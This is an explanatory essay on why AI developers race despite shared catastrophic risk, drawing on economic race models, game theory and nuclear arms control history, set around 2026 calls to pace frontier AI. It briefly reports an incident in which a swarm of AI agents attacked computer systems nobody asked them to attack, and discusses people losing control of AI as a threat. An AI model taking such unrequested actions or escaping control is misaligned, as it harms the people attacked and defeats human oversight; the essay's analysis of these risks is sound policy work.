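# Why rivals race to build dangerous technology, and what arms control teaches about changing their incentives

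## Why rivals who fear the same disaster may still race

A risky race is a contest to be the first to build a technology, where going faster raises the chance of a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. The developers, meaning whoever decides how fast to build, may be companies, laboratories or states. Economists have studied the competition in such races through patent races, and international relations scholars have studied the danger through the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2026, frontier AI, the development of the most capable artificial intelligence models, involved both the competition and the danger, and several of the people running the race publicly asked for it to slow down.

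### Agreement without a speed limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that if AI automates AI research, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. Some signers had considerable influence over the speed of development, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei.

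On 12 September Amodei made his own case in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, but he now wanted slower progress and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

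The replies took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads the AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that two other executives dissented. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough.

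No binding limit on speed followed. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) committed to internal controls, internal checks on them, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord has no provision on how fast the companies develop. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump described it as morally binding. Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still presented speed limits as a principle for future legislation,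 and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported growing calls in Washington for new restrictions.

One explanation is that the executives did not mean what they said. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose the appeal as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies that asked for them. The suspicion is reasonable, since public statements are easy to make. But a refusal would not prove insincerity, because a developer that wants the whole field to slow may still lose by slowing alone.

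### Total risk and added risk

Rivals who fear the same disaster may still race because each controls only its own speed. The total risk is the chance of disaster given what everyone does. A developer's added risk is how much its own decision to go faster raises that chance. When a developer chooses its speed, it weighs this added risk against its own gain. Most of the total risk may exist whatever it decides, so even a large total risk may not slow it down.

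In a hypothetical example, three equal companies each own a business worth $1 trillion if no disaster happens and nothing if one does. The chance of disaster is 30 percent if all three go at full speed and 26 percent if one slows down alone. That 4-point reduction in risk is worth about $40 billion to the company that slows down. If slowing down would cost it more than that in lost customers and market position, and it considers only its own finances, it will keep racing despite a 30 percent chance of ruin.

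A rival that slows down stands to lose its chance at the prize, meaning whatever the winner of the race gets and the others do not. In AI the prize may be commercial leadership, and for a state it may be military superiority. The rival must weigh that chance against the shared loss, which is the damage a disaster does to every developer and to the public, whoever caused it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing included both, as Basu (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

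The company in the example also imposes a cost of $40 billion on each of its two rivals, and a further cost on the public, but it counts neither in its decision. That part of its added risk is the hazard externality. Economists usually explain externalities with pollution, where the factory profits and the neighbors breathe the smoke. Here the factory owner breathes the smoke too, but that need not solve the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model of the race to build AI that matches humans in all areas. In the model, a catastrophe strikes all the players alike, yet a higher risk still fails to stop them. Bearing part of the damage makes a developer count only that part, and it does not make the prize for winning any smaller.

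If all three companies slow down together and the chance of disaster falls to 18 percent, each gains about $120 billion from the smaller danger. Revenue arrives later, which is a cost, but no company falls behind the others. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer in the race, is attractive because it removes the penalty for being the slow one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model from these same elements. In its illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan's rule serves only the labs' joint interest and leaves out everyone else's losses, so the labs in the model would want to slow down together even if they cared nothing for the public.

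Zuckerberg's objection that companies face "significant liability" for harm looks weaker in this light. Liability does shrink the externality by making a company pay for damage to others, but no company can pay more than it owns, and the damage from the disasters at issue would be many times that. Liability also doesn't change how much a company gains from being early. In Gan's analysis, the White House accord doesn't either, though its audits can make each model safer.

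This doesn't prove that a developer must race. If it values its own survival highly enough, a 4-percentage-point difference in risk may matter more to it than any prize, and its executives could lose their lives as well as their shares. We need evidence to tell how much fear restrains people in practice.

### Racing to be safe

States, and some companies, may race out of fear of what a rival would do if it won, as well as greed for the prize. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe and provoke a response. This can happen even if neither side wants conquest. A state that cannot be sure of its rival's intentions arms as a precaution. The rival sees the weapons but cannot tell why they were built, so it arms too, and both end up more heavily armed and no safer.

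*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this to the United States and China. Some writers believe that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world. That belief could set off an intense security dilemma even if it is false. AI may also be more destabilizing than earlier weapons, because governments cannot count it as they count aircraft or missiles, and so may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet committed to such a race. If they are right, American haste could push China into one.

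Amodei expresses the same fear in his call for restraint. He wrote that US companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. On this view, even a common rule among American companies would only shift the race from firms to states. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree.

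A developer may also believe that the world is safer if it stays ahead of its rivals. Amodei's version is the "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that others must match to attract staff and customers. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that the example works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the strategy, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races in order to set standards induces others to race as well.

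### Arms control

Governments have faced this problem before and have sometimes overcome it. Their efforts are usually called arms control, and the standard definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin start from the idea that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war breaks out.

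Arms control is a branch of strategy that a state pursues for its own advantage, with an adversary it still distrusts. It is different from disarmament, and Schelling remarked in a 1961 article, *The Future of Arms Control*, that it may not even reduce the level of armament. It includes any cooperation between rivals that limits weapons or their use, whether through a treaty, a tacit understanding or unilateral steps that each side matches.

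Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited destruction but left each country its deterrent. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". That is true only if both sides slow down by similar amounts and each can tell that the other has.

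The main episodes in the record run as follows.

- **1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan.
- **1946:** The United States proposes international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejects.
- **1950:** President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.
- **1958:** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union begin an informal pause in nuclear testing.
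- **1963:** The same three ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- **1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opens for signature.
- **1972:** Washington and Moscow limit missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and cap missile launchers; the Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- **1987:** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolishes a whole class of American and Soviet missiles.
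- **1991:** The two sides sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and announce matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons.
- **1996:** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature.
- **February 2026:** New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expires.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes early American nuclear policy as an effort to lock in a lead. Most of that lead was gone by the early 1960s, and the big bilateral treaties came after further rounds of competition had left both sides less secure. If limits become attractive only once neither side expects to win, 2026 was a difficult time to agree on limits for AI, because American companies still had a lead to protect.

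### The nuclear comparison and its limits

AI is usually compared to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Those who make the comparison point out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and affect the balance of power. They often base it on the scale of the possible harm, which has few other precedents in history. Fujimoto and Benz add the practical reason that no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers negotiating agreements they could verify.

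The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is imperfect in several ways. AI is a general-purpose technology with applications across the whole economy, whereas a nuclear warhead has one use. For that reason, most of the scholars in Hatz's review decline to call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race. A developer that forgoes a dangerous class of AI model may also forgo its uses in medical research and office software, while a state that scraps a class of missile gives up little besides the missile.

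Private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that companies weigh risks and rewards differently from governments and may undervalue the national interest. A government that wants to limit AI has to restrict its own companies as well as agree on terms with its rivals.

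A frontier AI model can also earn revenue from the day it is released. Missiles earn nothing and are expensive to maintain, so a cap on them saves both sides money, one of the shared interests that Schelling and Halperin named. Slowing AI development would save companies some spending on chips and power, but it would also delay the income that justifies that spending, and investors have already priced that income in.

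AI and nuclear weapons also differ in how a race could lead to disaster. Building warheads faster made the Cold War more dangerous, but a catastrophe still required someone to fire them, whether by choice or because of a mistake. Rendall and colleagues treat two dangers of an AI race, defeat by a rival and war, as familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which they consider new, is that people could lose control of the technology. In that case, haste in building it would be a direct cause of the disaster. According to several works in Hatz's review, the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 gave governments a common picture of the nuclear danger, but they have no such picture of the danger from AI.

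Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison, arguing that much of its use does not depend on close resemblance. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry even where the details differ. It makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international body. It also offers warnings. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to the others.

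The defense works better for reasoning about incentives than for copying institutions. An inspectorate designed for uranium may be useless for software, but the question of why a rival would accept inspection is much the same for both. Even the warnings rest on little evidence, because there has been only one nuclear arms race and nobody can rerun it without a given treaty to see whether the treaty made the difference.

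## Working out what one developer gains and loses by going faster

Suppose three labs are tied in a race for a prize worth 3 (in trillions of dollars, say). Each lab also owns a business worth 1, which we'll call its stake. It keeps this stake whether or not it wins, but a disaster would destroy the prize and all three stakes. Without a disaster, each lab can expect a third of the prize plus its stake, or 2 in all.

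One lab considers going faster. Speed would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, a gain of 0.15 (5 percent of 3). It would also raise the chance of disaster by 2 points, a loss of 0.04 (2 percent of 2). The net gain is 0.11, so the lab speeds up. The other two labs face the same choice and do the same. Each lab's chance of winning is now back where it started, but the chance of disaster has risen by 6 points, which leaves each lab 0.12 worse off.

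A lab that went back to its old pace alone would give up far more in odds than it gained in safety. Even a much more dangerous step would have tempted it. For those 5 points of odds, a lab acting alone would accept up to 7.5 points of added risk, because 7.5 percent of 2 is 0.15. (The limit is nearer 7 points if the lab allows for the fact that a disaster would destroy the extra 0.15 as well.)

The lab's calculation leaves out two effects on its rivals. Its extra 0.15 comes out of their expected winnings, so the three labs together gain nothing from it. Each rival also loses 0.04 from the added risk, which is the hazard externality. If the lab had to compensate its rivals for that risk, its total loss would rise to 0.12, and it would still speed up. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, the lab would gain nothing by speeding up and would hold back to avoid losing 0.04. In this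 example, the contest for the prize influences the lab's choice slightly more than the externality does. If the added risk were 3 points instead of 2, the lab's total loss with compensation would be 0.18, enough to stop it from speeding up.

### The price of a month

Real labs can speed up or slow down by small amounts, so Gan works out how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a lab to accept the delay. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and a larger share ends the period sooner.

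Gan measures danger as a hazard, a monthly rate that adds up over time. If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 0.12 gives a probability of about 11 percent, and a total of 1.39 gives 75 percent. Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability, and their knowledge makes all the later levels less dangerous. But people also spend more months living with systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, V would be negative, and the labs would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule.

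The other symbols are these:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward loses by coming a month later.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs could own at the end. With a prize of 3 and three stakes of 1, it is 3/6, or 0.5.
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to speed. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

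The condition for accepting a month of delay then follows in four steps.

1. A single lab's systems produce one Nth of the industry's hazard. If that lab alone waits a month, the hazard falls by V/N. A catastrophe would take everything the lab has, so this reduction is worth a fraction V/N of its expected wealth.
2. Waiting costs the lab a fraction r of that wealth, because everything arrives a month later.
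3. Waiting also worsens its odds. When the labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected wealth turns this into a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.
4. The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing lab's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule makes all the labs wait a month, the hazard falls by the whole of V, and no lab's odds of winning change because the labs stay level with each other. The only remaining loss is from discounting, at rate r, so the labs accept the delay if V ≥ r.

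Gan's calibration has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month (3 percent a year) and the same prize and stakes as the example above. It sets κ at 0.075, so that a lab with a year's lead over two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of 33. A month's delay then costs a lab about 1.7 points of odds. That is worth 0.05 to a lab that expects 2, or 2.5 percent of its wealth. Discounting brings the cost to 2.75 percent. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard it removes, a month must cut the hazard by three times that much, or 8.3 percent, before the lab will wait. Under a common rule 0.25 percent is enough. (These are percentages in units of hazard. Starting from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a cut of 8.3 percent would lower the chance by about 2 points.)

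The race leads to an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under the common rule. A rule that strict is close to a halt, because the labs spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research and rely on growth in that power to complete the takeoff. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe is 47 percent, with a 30-month takeoff.

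### Contest or externality

As in the three-lab example, racing labs are harder to slow than labs under a common rule because each wants better odds of winning and ignores the danger to others. Gan removes these two motives one at a time.

| | Hazard cut that makes a month of delay acceptable | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
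| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality remains, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain in its odds of winning. Neither force alone would make the labs spend half their computing power on capability research.

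These numbers describe an assumed scenario, and nobody has measured them in the AI industry. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the κ that makes this their best choice. The result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that hard in the face of that much danger, but not whether the contest among real labs is that strong.

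When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, a racing lab will wait a month for a 1.7 percent cut in the hazard. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and the externality becomes the larger cause. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because even without a contest, labs that ignored the danger to others would go faster than Gan assumed. No value fits either if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The model also leaves out income from customers, and each lab picks one pace and keeps to it, so no lab can react when a rival pulls ahead.

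In every case Gan reports, the common rule is safer than the race. I trust that result much more than the size of the difference.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

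The temptation to cut safety depends on how widely capability varies between teams, μ, and on the enmity between them, e. If capability varies a lot, skill decides the race and cutting safety gains a team little. Enmity runs from 0 for a team that does not care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each cuts safety until the better odds of winning no longer justify the extra risk. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. In the two-team case, halving enmity removes the risk.

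More information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay in front. The disaster could be extinction, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the same payoffs would fit an accident that led governments to ban the technology, which would also leave every firm with nothing.

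The labs in Gan's model also race harder when there are more of them, because each bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, each will accept a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 5.0 percent. That threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three labs and 10.6 percent with four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, a newcomer can make the others slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

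*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but whether it also raises the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. When there are few firms, extra resources may make them safer.

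One of the same economists had earlier found the reverse in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In the model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, and a disaster happens if the loosest developer crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival weakens itself without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the developer that most wants to win. A developer with no rivals would take no risk, and the worst number of competitors is two.

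Polborn considers a case where developers value winning at only a tenth of what they would lose in a disaster, but a small advantage greatly raises a developer's chance of winning. Polborn calculates that the risk of disaster is about 42 percent with two rivals, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. The risk falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are more rivals, while each developer's own loss in a disaster hardly changes. These figures are for the safest outcome the rivals can sustain. Complete recklessness by everyone is also stable, because no single developer can lower the risk by being careful.

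The models differ on the effect of having more rivals because they are built on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In Polborn's model, a newcomer adds no danger if it merely copies the most careless developer, whereas in Gan's model every lab adds some of its own. The case for merging AI projects, or for keeping new ones out, therefore depends on whether the risk builds up across all developers or comes mainly from the most careless one. Either seems possible if the danger is an AI escaping human control.

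### Why a developer's own share of the risk looks small

A developer can lose no more than everything it has. In the three-lab example, a lab loses 2 whether the disaster ruins three companies or kills everyone on Earth. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". If the public stands to lose 200, 2 percentage points of added risk raise its expected loss by 4, a hundred times the increase for the lab, but the lab makes the same choice as before.

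This limit matters most for a developer that is losing. Suppose a lab has no other business and only a 10 percent chance at the prize, so it is worth 0.3. Raising that chance to 15 percent would increase its value to 0.45, and the lab would accept up to a one-in-three chance of disaster in exchange. Anyone judging how dangerous a race is should therefore look at the finances of the weakest competitor as well as the leader's.

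Developers also argue that someone else will build the technology anyway. If a rival would take up the customers and staff that a cautious lab gave up, most of the 2 points of risk would arise even if that lab held back, and the lab's added risk might be half a point or nothing. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the 2026 model, used this reasoning to explain why the firms in it race for a goal with negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). The same reasoning explains why a higher risk doesn't deter the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. This result depends on the model's assumption that the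 rival would deploy the technology with the same chance of failure.

All three labs in the example could make this argument, and each could be right about the other two. If they all act on it, the chance of disaster rises by 6 percentage points, an increase none of them has counted. The argument is a reason to doubt that one lab's withdrawal would help much, but not a reason to oppose a common rule under which nobody else would build the technology either.

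Even for a single lab, the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway holds only if they would build it just as soon and just as dangerously. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a leader that stops may gain up to six months for safety research. A lab's speed may also change what its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams keep trimming their precautions slightly in response to one another, until all of them are running a risk that may be very high. A cut that looks negligible to the lab making it can therefore lead its rivals to make further cuts.

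A third argument is that the developer is safer than its rivals. Suppose a lab believes that the chance of disaster is 10 percent if it wins and 50 percent if a rival does. If going faster raises the lab's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, that shift lowers the risk of disaster by 2 points, as much as the extra speed adds. The lab would conclude that going faster adds no net risk, and if it trusted its rivals any less, racing would seem to reduce risk.

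*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this motive the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from the catastrophe multiplied by the developer's chance of building the technology safely minus its rival's chance. If two developers have equally low opinions of their rivals, the one that thinks the catastrophe would be worse therefore has the stronger reason to hurry.

Amodei's "race to the top" rests on a related claim, that the industry is safer with Anthropic in it. He mostly offers evidence of Anthropic's influence on other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. This is a better argument than the saviour premium, because good practices can spread without anyone going faster. But nobody can observe what the industry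 would be like without Anthropic, so his claim that its influence outweighs the acceleration it causes is a judgment by an interested party.

At most one of three labs can be the safest. If all three believe they are the safest and speed up, each lab's chance of winning goes back to a third. The benefit each expected disappears, but the 6 points of added risk remain. A lab that is right about its own safety has a reason to stay ahead, but that justifies going only as fast as it must to keep the lead.

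### Who decides how much risk is worth taking

So far the labs have weighed only their wealth. The people who run them could also die, or possibly live longer, as a result of the technology, and they may weigh these outcomes differently from the public.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer, which economists express as risk aversion. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, a common assumption in economics, they should stop after four and a half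 years, accepting a 4 percent risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, neither group should start.

Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. In a second version of Jones's model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree.

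A fast pace is therefore not proof of a harmful race. Some people would choose it even without rivals, because they expect AI to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. But a few people make the choice for everyone, and they may not be typical. Jones's model implies that the rich should be more cautious than the poor, since they have less to gain from extra consumption. However, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. At the value of life Jones uses for the United States, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person. A founder would presumably pay more than that to avoid the same risk, but the founder's shares may gain billions.

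A few people on the American atomic bomb project judged a risk to everyone. In 1942 its physicists asked whether the bomb's heat could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In his memoir, which Polborn quotes, Compton wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. By a later account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The lab in the three-lab example would accept more than 20,000 times that risk to improve its odds by 5 percentage points.

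Some physicists took the danger more seriously than others. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He had found unjustified assumptions in the calculations of Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm. On the drive to the first test, in 1945, Enrico Fermi joked that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at 10 percent. The same question came up in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the prospect.

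The physicists who judged that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of them concluded that the air would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions released. Polborn still calls the precision of "three in a million" a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb used a wrong model, which treated one of the bomb's ingredients, lithium-7, as nearly inert, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk of ignition. That seems high to me, since the argument about energy losses held at any temperature and did not depend on predicting the bomb's exact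 yield.

AI developers have no comparable calculation. The estimates Gan collects range from 5 to 75 percent, though they do not all refer to the same event. The public has at least heard these estimates, whereas the 1946 report stayed secret until 1973. Few people outside the bomb project knew that anyone had worried about the atmosphere until a magazine article appeared in 1959, fourteen years after the test.

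## Telling which game the rivals are in

Each of the three labs in the earlier example did better by speeding up, no matter what the other two did, but all three ended up worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People who argue that nobody can stop the AI race usually have this game in mind. But rivals who fear a shared disaster may be in a different game, and an agreement that would work in one game can fail in another.

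### Three games

Suppose two rivals each choose between racing and holding back. The table gives one side's payoffs in three games, and the other side's are the mirror image. Zero means things stay as they are.

| The rival | This side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Races | Holds back | −1.4 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
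| Races | Races | −0.45 | −1.35 | 0.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −0.45, although both would have gotten 0 by holding back. Promising to hold back does little to prevent this, because each side would gain 0.5 by breaking the promise while the other kept it. An agreement needs enforcement by someone who can detect a breach and penalize the cheater by more than 0.5.

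The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here, a side that races against a rival that holds back loses 0.5, so neither side wants to cheat. But a side that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing then yields −1.35 and holding back yields −2.2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. An agreement therefore has to give each side enough assurance that the other is holding back.

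In deadlock, each side would rather both race, for a payoff of 0.5, than both hold back. Neither wants an agreement, and better inspection wouldn't change that. The payoffs would have to change first, for example through a smaller prize or a reward for restraint.

### How much danger makes restraint stable

The numbers in the table come from applying the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post that a philosophy teacher published in August 2026. It was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that rivals could not agree to leave superintelligence unbuilt unless they put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". The model has four quantities:

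- W is what a side gains by winning the race and keeping control of its AI.
- L is what a side loses if its rival wins and keeps control.
- D is what a disaster costs each side.
- q is the probability of disaster if anyone builds the technology.

If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are then:

- Racing alone: (1 − q)W − qD
- Holding back alone: −(1 − q)L − qD
- Both racing: (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD

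Mutual restraint is stable if racing alone is worth less than zero, which is true when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. The threshold reaches Ash's 50 percent only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

In the table's first two games, W and L are 1 and D is 9. The chance of disaster is 5 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 15 percent in the stag hunt. The deadlock has the same chance of disaster as the prisoner's dilemma, but W is 3, so a side can win more than it can lose to its rival. As the chance of disaster rises, the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma at 10 percent and a stag hunt at 25 percent.

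The stag hunt arises because the risk a side adds by racing depends on what its rival does. If the rival holds back, a side that races creates the whole danger. If the rival races, a second racer adds nothing to the danger that already exists. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a good argument for racing only when the rival is racing. In the three-lab example, each lab's haste added the same 2 points of risk whatever the others did, so reassurance about the others would not have changed its choice.

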